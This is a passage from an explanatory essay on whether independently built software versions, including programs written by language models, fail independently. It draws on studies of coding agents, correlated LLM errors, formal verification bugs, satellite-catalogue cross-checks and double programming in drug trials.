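A developer could skip θ and test the pair directly, but this takes many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, engineers must see it handle about 46,000 demands without failing. Engineers ran this kind of test on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. If ten serious storms hit a reservoir each year, 46,000 storms would take 4,600 years. The modelers could simulate the storms instead, but the simulator would be another world model, and its builder may have forgotten the jammed gate too.

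We can sometimes bound the number of joint failures without knowing both difficulty functions. If one method has the same θ on every input, its θ has zero covariance with any other method's, and the two fail independently however much the other's θ varies. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*, studied a more realistic case, a reactor protection system with two channels, only one of which contained software. Engineers had sorted the demands on it into fewer than twenty types and estimated how often the hardware would fail on each. For the software, they had only an average failure rate.

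Bishop and colleagues therefore assumed the worst case, in which the software's failures all fall on the types of demand that the other channel handles least well. Suppose the other channel fails 10% of the time on the hardest 1% of demands, and the software fails on 0.11% of demands overall. If all the software's failures are among that hardest 1%, both channels fail together on 0.0011 × 0.1 of demands, or about 110 in a million. This is nearly a hundred times the rate that independence would give, but the engineers can defend it, provided the two channels fail independently within each type of demand.

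The method depends on knowing the difficulty function of one channel. This is feasible for pumps and valves because engineers have records of how they fail, but there are no such records for reservoir models. With language models, a developer could at least produce enough versions to estimate θ, if there were a trusted program to check them against. The Launch Interceptor problem has such a program, but a developer modeling a reservoir would have to wait for storms to check the versions.

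## Do AI systems make more independent builders than people?

Three groups of researchers found in 2026 that programs written by language models do not fail independently either. Their failures overlap less than those of human-written programs on some tasks and more on others. N-version programming used to require paying several teams, but a developer can now have language models write dozens of versions at lower cost, so even a small gain in reliability might be worth having.

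### The Launch Interceptor task again

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model plus a harness, the software that lets the model edit files and run programs. The researchers used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them, and asked each combination to write one program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Every agent received the original specification word for word, fifteen sample inputs with answers and a function for comparing numbers, much as the students had.

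Of the 69 attempts, twelve produced no program, five produced one that crashed immediately, and four produced one that gave a wrong answer in the acceptance test of 200 random cases. The researchers ran the other 48 programs on a million random inputs and checked them against their own reference program.

These programs were more reliable than the students'. More than half of them (27) never failed, compared with 6 of the students' 27, and the average program failed on 387 inputs in a million, while the students' average was about 700. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, which is 29 standard deviations above the 115 that Knight and Leveson's formula predicts if failures are independent.

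Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. It mainly affected two of the fifteen conditions, which both test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, these programs wrongly report that the points don't fit. The students had also had trouble with points that lie almost on a line.

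Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for a smaller group of failures, where the specification didn't say which of two angles to compare and the choice mattered after rounding, but wrong for the failures involving circles. Whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size has a definite answer, and the agents that got it wrong had made a mistake in mathematics.

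### Eighteen programs with one mistake

Comparing 429 with 115 makes the programs look more independent than they are. Ron and colleagues do not give the following breakdown, which is calculated from their published totals.

The worst program failed 10,469 times, so often that some of its failures would coincide with other programs' failures by chance. It accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without it, the expected number drops to about 31, but the observed number stays at 429, fourteen times as many.

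The published totals fit this pattern:

| Programs | Failures of each in a million inputs | Failures shared with other programs |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | None |
| 16 | 419 | All 419 |
| 1 | About 970 | The same 419 |
| 1 | 10,469 | The same 419 |
| 2 | 10 | All 10, with each other |
| 1 | About 435 | None |

So 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. The difficulty function θ is about 0.375 on those inputs and close to zero on nearly all the others.

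When three programs vote, the average number of failures drops from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. They tried all 17,296 possible trios, and 11,844 never failed. Of the 5,452 that failed at least once, 5,406 contained at least two of the eighteen programs, and these trios account for almost all the failures that remained after voting. Voting helped very little on the 419 hard inputs, where a single program fails 37.5% of the time and a trio 31%.

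Most of the improvement came from outvoting the one bad program. Without that program, single programs failed 173 times on average and trios 123 times, so voting cut failures by a factor of 1.4 instead of 3. For the students' programs, the factor was 19, or 11 without their worst program. On this task, the students were the more independent builders, although the agents wrote better programs.

A larger vote, among all 48 programs, would have been right on every input, because the 30 correct programs would have outvoted the other 18. But if seven more agents had made the same mistake, the vote would have failed on all 419 inputs. Ron and colleagues generated only one program per combination, and they expect a rerun to change the exact counts.

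### How much of the possible gain does voting deliver?

A single task with one dominant mistake is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, leaving out those that nearly all or hardly any AI-written programs could solve. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages from three kinds of prompt: one simply asked for a solution, one asked the model to reason step by step, and one asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests and ran the rest on about thirty further tests per problem.

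They wanted to separate the benefit of diversity from the quality of the programs. Three excellent programs will do well in a vote even if they always fail together, simply because they rarely fail. The researchers therefore defined redundancy effectiveness, the share of the possible gain that voting actually delivers:

redundancy effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) ÷ (R_independent − R_single)

Reliability, R, is the chance of passing every test for a problem. R_single is the average reliability of the individual programs, R_vote is the reliability of their majority vote, and R_independent is the reliability the vote would have if the same programs failed independently.

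Suppose three programs each fail one of twenty tests. None of them passes every test, so R_single is 0. Each fails a given test with probability 0.05, so if they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail it is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

The vote then passes all twenty tests with a probability of about 0.86, which is R_independent. The actual R_vote is 1 if the three programs fail different tests, because the vote then passes everything, and 0 if at least two fail the same test. One trio is therefore weak evidence about independence, so Nogueira and colleagues add up the actual gains over many groups of programs and divide by the sum of the possible gains. A result of 1 means that the programs do as well as independent ones, and 0 means that voting adds nothing.

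Effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. Reliability rose from 0.88 with a single program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. If the programs had failed independently, reliability with five would have been about 0.95. When all the programs came from one model, effectiveness dropped to 0.27 with three and 0.24 with five.

Voting also never beat the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had a reliability of 0.98 by itself. The best combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

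Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, than on ordinary tests. Nogueira and colleagues measured how many standard deviations two programs' shared failures were above the number expected by chance. The average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of this rise comes from the measure, because the highest possible score with T tests is √(T − 1), and each problem had ten ordinary tests but about twenty edge cases. As a share of that maximum, the average rose from roughly 68% to 77%, a smaller increase than in the raw scores. The increase is still bad for safety, because the storms that flood a reservoir are also edge cases.

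The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs to find out what had gone wrong. Most of the 34 programs that failed on one problem had made the same mistake. They judged a grid by overall quantities such as its dimensions when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. The 34 programs still failed in sixteen different patterns. Since one mistake can make programs fail on different inputs, a low overlap in failures doesn't prove that the builders reasoned differently. Brilliant and her colleagues had found the reverse in students' programs, where different mistakes caused failures on the same inputs.

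### People and models on the same problems

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI builders directly in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. They chose three old contest problems and had thousands of solutions that people wrote before language models were common. They then had fourteen models write thousands more in C, C++, Java and Pascal.

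The researchers looked at pairs of programs instead of votes, and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same test. They then divided the failure rate of a single program by that of a pair. If programs fail once in 10,000 tests and do so independently, a pair fails once in 100 million, so the ratio is 10,000. To compare builders of equal quality, they removed the worst programs from each pool until the average failure rates matched.

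| Problem | Average failure rate | Two people | Two models | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | 1 in 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | – | 100,000 |

AI models were far more independent than people on the first problem and somewhat less independent than people on the other two. But on Factovisors, the models become more independent than people if the researchers keep only programs good enough to bring the average failure rate down to one in a million.

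In almost every comparison, the best pair was one program by a person and one by a model. On some selections of programs for the 3n+1 problem, such pairs did even better than they would have if their failures were independent. The reason is clear in this case. The problem gives two integers and asks for the longest of certain sequences that start between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, people's programs failed about 43% of the time and commercial models' programs about 2.5%. That is exactly the number of tests in which the first integer is larger than the second. Many people had apparently assumed that the smaller one would come first.

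Littlewood and Miller described this situation, in which different inputs are hard for different methods. It may not carry over to new problems, though. Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that programs for such problems and discussions of them have been online for years, so the commercial models may have learned about this mistake from people who had made it. The smaller open models in the study did fail on the same 3,725 tests as people.

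The highest ratios need careful interpretation. With 5,000 tests, any program that fails at all has a failure rate of at least one in 5,000, so a pool with an average failure rate of one in 100,000 can contain at most 5% faulty programs. A single remaining fault can then decide the result. Almeida and colleagues also warn about a ratio of 2.9 million, which they got by pairing people's programs with those of open models on the 3n+1 problem. The reliability of these pairs came almost entirely from the people's programs.

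### Shared errors outside programming

Building a world model takes factual knowledge and judgment as well as code, and language models share errors there too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

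Random picking is a weak standard of comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met would also often choose the same one. But a tempting wrong answer harms a vote just as much, whatever makes it tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often rejected the correct answer.

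People may be more independent than AI systems in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, the human range comes from earlier work, and the correlations depend on which questions are used. When something unlikely happens, everyone who sensibly called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, so a set of questions with many surprises will produce high correlations among any forecasters. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions.

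Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own company.

### Which differences between builders matter?

Choosing different models matters most. In the contest problems, Nogueira and colleagues compared votes among three programs that had something in common with votes among three that did not:

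| What the three programs share or differ in | Effectiveness if the same | Effectiveness if different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Some pairs of models did much better than 0.44. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Asking a model for an unconventional solution barely changed which tests its programs failed.

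Researchers disagree about whether mixing programming languages helps. Almeida and colleagues found that it worked very well. On the 3n+1 problem, with a failure rate of one in 20,000, pairing a C++ program with a Java program, both written by language models, gave a ratio of about 44,000, more than twice what independence would give. But Ron and colleagues found that the same 419 inputs caused shared failures among the Python programs, among the Rust programs and among the Pascal programs. Plausibly, a different language helps against mistakes that come from the language, such as numbers too large for a variable, but not against a mistake in geometry. If so, changing the language would not help with a reservoir model that leaves out the jammed gate.

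Almeida and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Higher temperatures made the programs' failures overlap less on two of the three problems, but they also made more programs unusable. On Factovisors, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 at the lowest temperature to 1,964 at the highest.

The evidence is less clear on whether better models are more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, even if they come from different companies. On one leaderboard, agreement was about two percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and more than five points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlap less with those of other models, because stronger models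 avoid the simple errors that weak models have in common. These findings can both be true, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and asked whether they gave the same answer, while Nogueira and colleagues asked whether two programs failed the same tests. Neither study shows how the failures of the very largest models overlap when they write code, since Nogueira and colleagues left those models out, partly because of the cost.

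A developer would like to know which models to combine before they build anything. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary text. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts fifty times each, and then used a compression program to compare the answers. If C(x) is the compressed length of a text x, the distance between two texts is

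(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

where xy is one text followed by the other. Texts with many patterns in common compress well together, so their distance is small. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with scrambled copies of the answers, which let them remove the part of the distance that only reflected how often each character occurred.

They then measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten sets of test questions, allowing for how often the other models gave that answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, this agreement was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Sorting the pairs by differences in meaning instead made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139). The method takes little compute and needs no oracle, but the relationship is weak, with a correlation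 of about −0.2 after the researchers allowed for accuracy and meaning. They have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a vote more reliable.

The most promising combination in these studies is still a person and a language model, but that combination may be getting harder to obtain. Almeida and colleagues used programs written before language models were common, and they note that people now often write code with AI assistance. A reservoir owner who pays for a human version may get a second AI version if the hydrologist asks a language model for help with the water-balance equation.

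### Why the researchers draw different conclusions

Ron and colleagues recommend N-version programming with coding agents, but Nogueira and colleagues conclude that current models aren't independent enough for it. Their conclusions differ more than their results because they compare voting with different baselines.

Ron and colleagues compare a trio with the average single program. Nogueira's results are also encouraging by that standard, since a vote of five cuts the share of failures from 12% to 9%. Nogueira and colleagues instead compare a vote with independent programs and with the best single model. By that standard, Ron's results are discouraging, because all eleven OpenAI Codex programs that passed the acceptance test also passed all million inputs, so any one of them would have done better than the average trio. Almeida and colleagues are optimistic partly because they compare models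 with people, who set a low bar on the 3n+1 problem.

The best single model is the right comparison for a developer who knows which one it is. A developer working on contest problems can find out by running tests. But the Codex programs had passed the same 200 acceptance cases as the program that went on to fail 10,469 times, so even a decent test may not reveal the best model. The owner of a reservoir has few floods to test against and will probably have to choose without knowing. The average single model is the fairer comparison for that owner, and it is worth using several different models to protect against picking a bad one. This protects much less against a mistake that a third of all models would make.

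## Which errors can agreement not reveal?

Comparing versions cannot reveal an error in anything that all of them share, such as the old survey of the reservoir's surface area. It tests only the work the builders did after they separated, not the shared requirements, definitions, data or theory they started from.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the survey is wrong, and each builder has a separate 10% chance of making some other mistake. A single model is then right with probability 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. If two models agree, probably neither builder made such a mistake. If we ignore the small chance that two separate mistakes give the same answer, the probability that they are right rises to 95%. Eight more models that agree would not raise it further, because all ten would agree just as often if the survey were wrong.

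Comparing versions is good at finding implementation errors, where a program doesn't do what its author intended. It is much worse at finding errors of meaning, where the program works as intended but its author misunderstood the data or the world.

### Two routes to the same wrong number

Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes an error of meaning that survived an elaborate cross-check. The software compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak's and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT), each with about 70,000 objects, and counted several kinds of defect, such as objects that one catalogue lists as in orbit and the other as gone.

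To guard against mistakes, the software computed each count in two ways. One used a Python program to work directly on the catalogue files. The other converted the catalogues into a database of 2.3 million linked facts and queried it in a different language, SPARQL. The two methods agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong.

| What the software counted | Result by both routes | Corrected result |
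|---|---|---|
| Objects in orbit in one catalogue and gone in the other | 932 | 261, later 220 |
| Objects missing from GCAT | 900 | 622 |
| Lost objects that CelesTrak does not mark as lost | 1,104 | 1,094 |

The largest error came from misreading GCAT's status codes. The programmers had guessed what the codes meant from the data instead of reading GCAT's page of definitions. They listed the codes they thought meant "gone" and treated every other code as "in orbit". But a GCAT record covers one phase of an object's flight, and the code gives the event that ended that phase. GCAT's record for Gemini 8, for example, ends when it docked with another vehicle, while CelesTrak records its landing. Both are correct, but the software treated "docked" as "in orbit" and counted a contradiction. Docking and attachment codes alone produced 500 of the 932 contradictions.

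Both routes imported the list of codes from the same file, so they could never differ on what a code meant. Rovai points out that this is worse than ordinary N-version programming, in which each team reads the specification for itself. Two teams may interpret an unclear passage differently, as the coding agents did with the angles in the Launch Interceptor task, and comparing their programs can expose the ambiguity.

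A further check on the database could not independently confirm the results, because it selected the same entries that the counts were based on. It found 3,564 defects, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts, but the totals would have matched whatever the errors were.

The "in orbit" default caused most of the false contradictions. If the software had counted a contradiction only when a code was explicitly on a "gone" list or an "in orbit" list, it would have found 208 contradictions, all genuine. The water-balance equation similarly treats every gate as working by default.

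### Why the correction was wrong too

The programmers found these errors when they went over the data again because the results "felt thin", not because a check had failed. This time they read GCAT's definitions, removed docking and similar codes from the comparison, and reclassified as destroyed the objects that had exploded or collided. These changes reduced the count to 261.

They also built three automatic checks to catch such errors in future. The first lists any status code that the software has not assigned to a category. The second groups the unexplained disagreements by what each catalogue records, so a person can look for odd patterns. The third compares the files GCAT offers with the files the software loaded. All three exposed problems in the original code. The corrected code was also a fair test of the checks, because it contained another mistake that nobody knew about yet.

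The mistake was to treat explosions and collisions as final. Under GCAT's definitions, a satellite can survive a collision, and an exploded satellite stays in the catalogue as a piece of debris. GCAT lists these later phases in a separate event catalogue, which the software never read. Once Rovai included it, 42 of the 261 contradictions disappeared and a new one appeared, leaving 220. The 42 included those for Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, which collided in 2009 and which both catalogues still list as in orbit.

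The checks missed this for different reasons. The first check found nothing because the programmers had assigned every code to a category, though two were in the wrong one. The second check showed 44 objects that GCAT listed as exploded or collided and CelesTrak listed as in orbit, but the programmers believed that an explosion removes a satellite from orbit, so they took these as genuine contradictions. The third check covered only the part of GCAT's index headed as main catalogues, and the event catalogue was on the same page under another heading.

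In each case, the people who had misunderstood the codes also decided what the check would look for or how to read its result. A line-by-line reading of the definitions finally exposed the mistake, after somebody questioned the code for collisions. The count of 220 may still not be final, because a separate GCAT file that gives the latest phase of every object leads to 219. Only 208 objects appear in both results, although Rovai can explain every difference.

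### Asking a language model for an independent check

People wrote the satellite software, but Rovai also tested whether language models would have done better if asked for the second route. Three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) saw the original, faulty code and wrote another program for the same count. Each model answered five versions of the request, five times each. Some versions asked for an "independent" route, some forbade sharing code, and some included GCAT's definitions word for word.

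Of the 75 programs, 72 returned 932. One returned zero because it misread a file, and two written by Opus stopped without giving a count. Only one of those two would have exposed the original mistake. It stopped because it found codes that nobody had classified, and it listed them.

Supplying the definitions didn't help. Of the 30 programs written with them, 29 returned 932. The other stopped at two undocumented codes. Its comments correctly explained that an exploded object continues as debris, but its counting rule still matched the original's on the codes that mattered.

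An earlier run suggests that the models were following the example. Rovai had accidentally removed the mistake while paraphrasing the original code, so the code in the prompt gave 208. Of the 30 programs from that run, 22 also gave 208. Most of the others failed because they read the files incorrectly, for example by guessing the wrong column name, and none differed because the model had gone back to the source.

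The experiment is small, with one task, one family of models and five answers for each combination. The models had no tools, so they couldn't have fetched the event catalogue. Most importantly for N-version modeling, every model saw the first version before writing the second, unlike the students in 1986 and the coding agents in 2026. The results are a good reason not to show a model the first version and then ask for an independent one, but the experiment didn't test what the same models would have written from the catalogues and definitions alone.

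Asking a model to find a mistake may work better than asking it to repeat the calculation. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents, nearly all using the same model, build programs that check the answers of automated provers. One component, a formal description of a programming language, went through six reviews in separate sessions, where reviewers looked for counterexamples. It failed four of the reviews, although it had fully passed the agents' own validation program every time. Philipp still warns that separate sessions do not make the errors of one model family independent, particularly in specifications and reviews.

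### What survives a proof

In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification. This removes implementation errors more thoroughly than voting does, so the bugs that remain after it give some idea of where errors occur when the code itself is right.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They found 16, of which 11 were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and operating system, three in the verification tools and two in specifications. None were in the verified protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right.

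Many of the eleven came from false assumptions about the environment. One system, Chapar, used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent updates to each other over a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. If a packet was lost, the receiving server's users might never see that update.

The specification of another system, IronFleet, had a gap. A client that gets no reply will often resend its request, and the server should not carry it out twice, since the request might be a payment. IronFleet's code prevented this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap, and that in their view the protection was not part of linearizability, the property they had set out to prove. The two groups of experts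 had understood the term differently, and a user could easily have relied on the wrong interpretation.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, but later work has found a similar pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) found no problems in the compiler's verified parts. Most of the bugs were in the final stage, which prints assembly instructions. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that 105 million random tests of a verified compression program in 2026 exposed no memory errors in the verified code. The tests did find a bug in an unverified file reader and another in the software that runs all programs written in Lean, the language of the proof.

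*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports on HACL*, a cryptographic library with 245,000 lines of verified source code, in use since 2017. Its developers twice found bugs in the specifications they were checking the code against. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified code that connect the library to different kinds of computer.

Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library that his company Cryspen maintains. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported an error in the library's specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the divisor before dividing and drops the remainder. ML-KEM divides by 3,329 when it compresses a number and by a power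 of two when it decompresses one. The specification added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down, in both cases. With one-bit values, decompressing 0 therefore gives 832 instead of 0.

Symbolic Software, which was in a public quarrel with Cryspen, overstated the error by claiming that it affects every input at five settings. With eleven-bit values, for example, 0 still decompresses to 0. But the arithmetic confirms that the specification was wrong.

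Comparison could have revealed this error. The code and the specification were two versions of the same published standard, and the code was right. Any attempt to prove that they matched should have failed, but the build settings made the prover accept that proof without checking it. Even then, a comparison would have shown only that the two differed, and someone had to read the standard to find out which was wrong.

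*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found specification errors that had survived for years in code that others had verified. In one, the definition of a valid buffer checked the length of the data instead of the buffer's capacity.

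You can look for gaps in a specification by breaking the program on purpose, as Fonseca and colleagues did, and checking whether it still passes. *MutDafny* (2025) automates this for programs in the Dafny language and tests the method on 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs. If an altered program behaves wrongly but still passes, the specification is too weak. This works when the programmer handled a case that the specification's author forgot. If both forgot the jammed gate, the program has no code for handling it, so there is nothing to alter.

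A proof can also be correct but be about the wrong problem. Philipp tested Sundance, a program that looks for contradictions among assumptions and writes a proof when it finds one. Sundance ignored commands to withdraw an assumption, so it reported a contradiction involving one that the user had already withdrawn. A verified checker accepted the proof because it was valid for the problem Sundance had solved, which still included the withdrawn assumption.

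A second verifier catches some errors but not all. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every proof, and other programmers have written separate kernels for comparison. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists several flaws that let the official kernel accept proofs of false statements. The separate kernel nanoda caught two false proofs that exploited one of these flaws but accepted one that exploited another.

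### Listing what the versions share

Rovai recommends listing every definition the routes share and checking each against the original source instead of against another calculation. A program can do part of this. In the satellite software, it showed that both routes imported the same four sets of codes and the same two file readers.

Philipp keeps a similar list, called a trust manifest, of everything that users must still take on trust, such as unverified file readers and steps that a proof skips. Another tool compares the skipped steps in the code with the manifest and reports an error if they differ. Published standards can also contain mistakes, so the original source may need checking. For example, Philipp found a misplaced parenthesis in the published standard for the language that many provers use.

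For the reservoir, the list might begin like this:

| Shared by all the models | How it could be wrong | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Surface area from an old survey | Silt has filled the edges | Survey the reservoir again |
| Inflow records from one river gauge | The gauge reads too low in floods | Measure a flood with another instrument |
| The 10.0 m limit | The dam has sunk since the engineers set the limit | Measure the height of the dam |
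| The assumption that the gates obey commands | A gate can jam | Test the gates and read the repair records |

The owner can also test the models as a whole. On a dry day with almost no inflow, opening both gates for six hours releases 2.16 million cubic meters of water. Models that use the old area of 2 km² predict that the level will fall by 1.08 m. If the true area is 1.6 km², it will fall by 1.35 m, and anyone reading the gauge will notice the difference. The test doesn't show which item is wrong, because the level would also fall by 1.35 m if the area were 2 km² and the gates together released 125 cubic meters a second instead of 100. The owner also learns nothing about jammed gates if both gates work that day.

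The hardest errors to list are omissions that every builder made, because a program that can find an imported file still can't find a term that nobody wrote. Fonseca and colleagues partly solved this problem by collecting bugs already found in similar, unverified systems and checking whether the verified ones had them too. A reservoir owner could do the same with accident reports from other dams, checking for each accident whether any of the models could have predicted it.

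## How do drug trials and medicine use independent recalculation?

In many drug trials, a second programmer repeats the statistical analysis before the company sends its results to a regulator, a practice the industry calls double programming. Radiotherapy clinics recalculate radiation doses with a second program, and researchers who summarize medical evidence often have two people copy the same numbers from published papers. Someone then compares the two results, investigates the differences and uses a single corrected answer, rather than choosing a result by vote as in N-version programming.

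### How double programming works

Suppose a company tests a blood-pressure drug on 400 patients. The statistical analysis plan sets out how the company will calculate its results, for example as the average change in blood pressure between the start of treatment and week 12. A dataset specification then defines every variable the analysis needs. It might define a patient's starting blood pressure as the last reading before the first dose.

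The production programmer writes a program that turns the collected data into analysis datasets, then turns those into the tables for the company's report. A second programmer writes another program from the same plan, specification and data, without seeing the first programmer's code. A third program then compares the two programmers' datasets value by value and lists every difference.

Suppose the comparison shows that patient 17's starting blood pressure is 152 in one dataset and 148 in the other. The patient had two readings on the day of the first dose, one before it and one after. The production programmer looked only at the dates and took the later reading, but the specification requires the earlier one. The production programmer corrects the code and reruns the comparison, and the two programmers continue until no differences remain. If the specification doesn't cover a case, for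 instance because nobody recorded the time of a reading, the trial's statistician has to decide.

Since the programmers continue until they agree, their final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The number and causes of the differences in the first comparison would be more informative.

### Do regulators require it?

Regulators require companies to check their statistical programs, but they don't require double programming. The main international rules are in E6(R3), a guideline on good clinical practice from the International Council for Harmonisation, which aligns drug regulation between countries. The guideline calls for risk-based quality control at each stage of data handling. *Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization* (Finnemeyer and Phares, 2026) reproduces its section on statistical programming. Under that section, sponsors, the organizations responsible for trials, should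 ensure "appropriate and documented quality control" but can choose the method.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency both refer to ICH's guidance for checks on statistical analysis. The FDA's draft edition of E6(R3) also allows a different approach if it satisfies the law. The British regulator's 2012 guide is more specific and names independent programming first among several acceptable methods. A trial can instead check the output against the raw data and review the code, for example. Gamble, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*, found no regulation specifically about validating statistical programs.

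Double programming is common. Gamble and colleagues surveyed Britain's registered academic trials units in 2017, and 24 of the 31 that replied used it, mostly for a trial's main result. Only three of the 24 had considered how to use it as part of a formal risk assessment. An internal survey by Finnemeyer and Phares's working group suggests that drug companies and their contractors consistently apply their most thorough level of checking to all their standardized datasets. For tables and figures, their methods range from a review by another person to three separate programs.

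The method suits this kind of software. Programmers usually adapt an analysis program to one trial, and it only has to give the right results for that trial's data. Finnemeyer and Phares explain that companies have not thought it worth testing such programs as thoroughly as software for general use. With a second program, the company can also show an inspector evidence that its results are reproducible.

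### Which errors survive double programming?

An error in the analysis plan, the specification or the data can reach both programs, as the misread status codes did in the satellite software. Finnemeyer and Phares add that two programmers can misunderstand a correct specification in the same way.

The programmers also do not work entirely separately. The second programmer usually checks the new program against the first one's results and occasionally sees the code. At worst, according to Finnemeyer and Phares, the second programmer reverse-engineers the first result and repeats its errors. This could happen when a deadline is close and the results for one of 400 patients still differ.

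Randall and Coar, in *Assessing Performance of Risk-based Testing* (2020), warn that mistakes happen even with full independent reproduction. Finnemeyer and Phares give no figure for how often the two programs differ at first or how many errors remain at the end. The case for double programming seems to rest more on experience than on measurement.

Finnemeyer and Phares want companies to use independent recalculation more selectively. They would rate each dataset or table by how likely a programming error is and how much harm it would do. Companies would write a second program to check a figure that shows whether the drug works and relies on complicated calculations. They might check a simple list of side effects less thoroughly.

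### Language models as the second programmer

Language models could make second programs much cheaper, but the systems described in 2026 use them for narrower tasks. In *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026), ChatGPT handles plain-language questions about data from two trials of cooling treatment for newborns with brain injuries, and Claude, a model from a different company, independently validates the results. The system accepts a number only if it also passes fixed, programmed checks, and it saves the database query that produced the number. If one repair attempt doesn't resolve a case, the system gives no answer.

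Choosing models from two companies makes sense because Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors. But both models here still depend on the same database and variable definitions, as two human programmers would. The developers intend the system for research and education.

In *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, Lu, Zheng and Han (2026) present PROVE, which looks for inconsistencies among the finished tables of a trial report. They tested it on ten synthetic sets of cancer-trial data and tables, each with a clean copy and a copy containing 15 planted discrepancies. They concluded that language models are most useful for recognizing when differently worded labels mean the same thing, and that ordinary programs should still check the numbers. The test is limited because researchers can plant only the kinds of mistakes they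 have thought of.

Neither system does the second programmer's whole job, which is to write a complete analysis from the plan. A company that gave this job to a language model would have to keep the first program out of the prompt, because the models in Rovai's experiment so faithfully repeated the code they saw. It would also have to satisfy regulators. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on using AI to support decisions about drugs. According to Finnemeyer and Phares, the guidance would have companies define what the model is for, assess the risk and plan how to show that it is credible.

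### Recalculating a radiation dose

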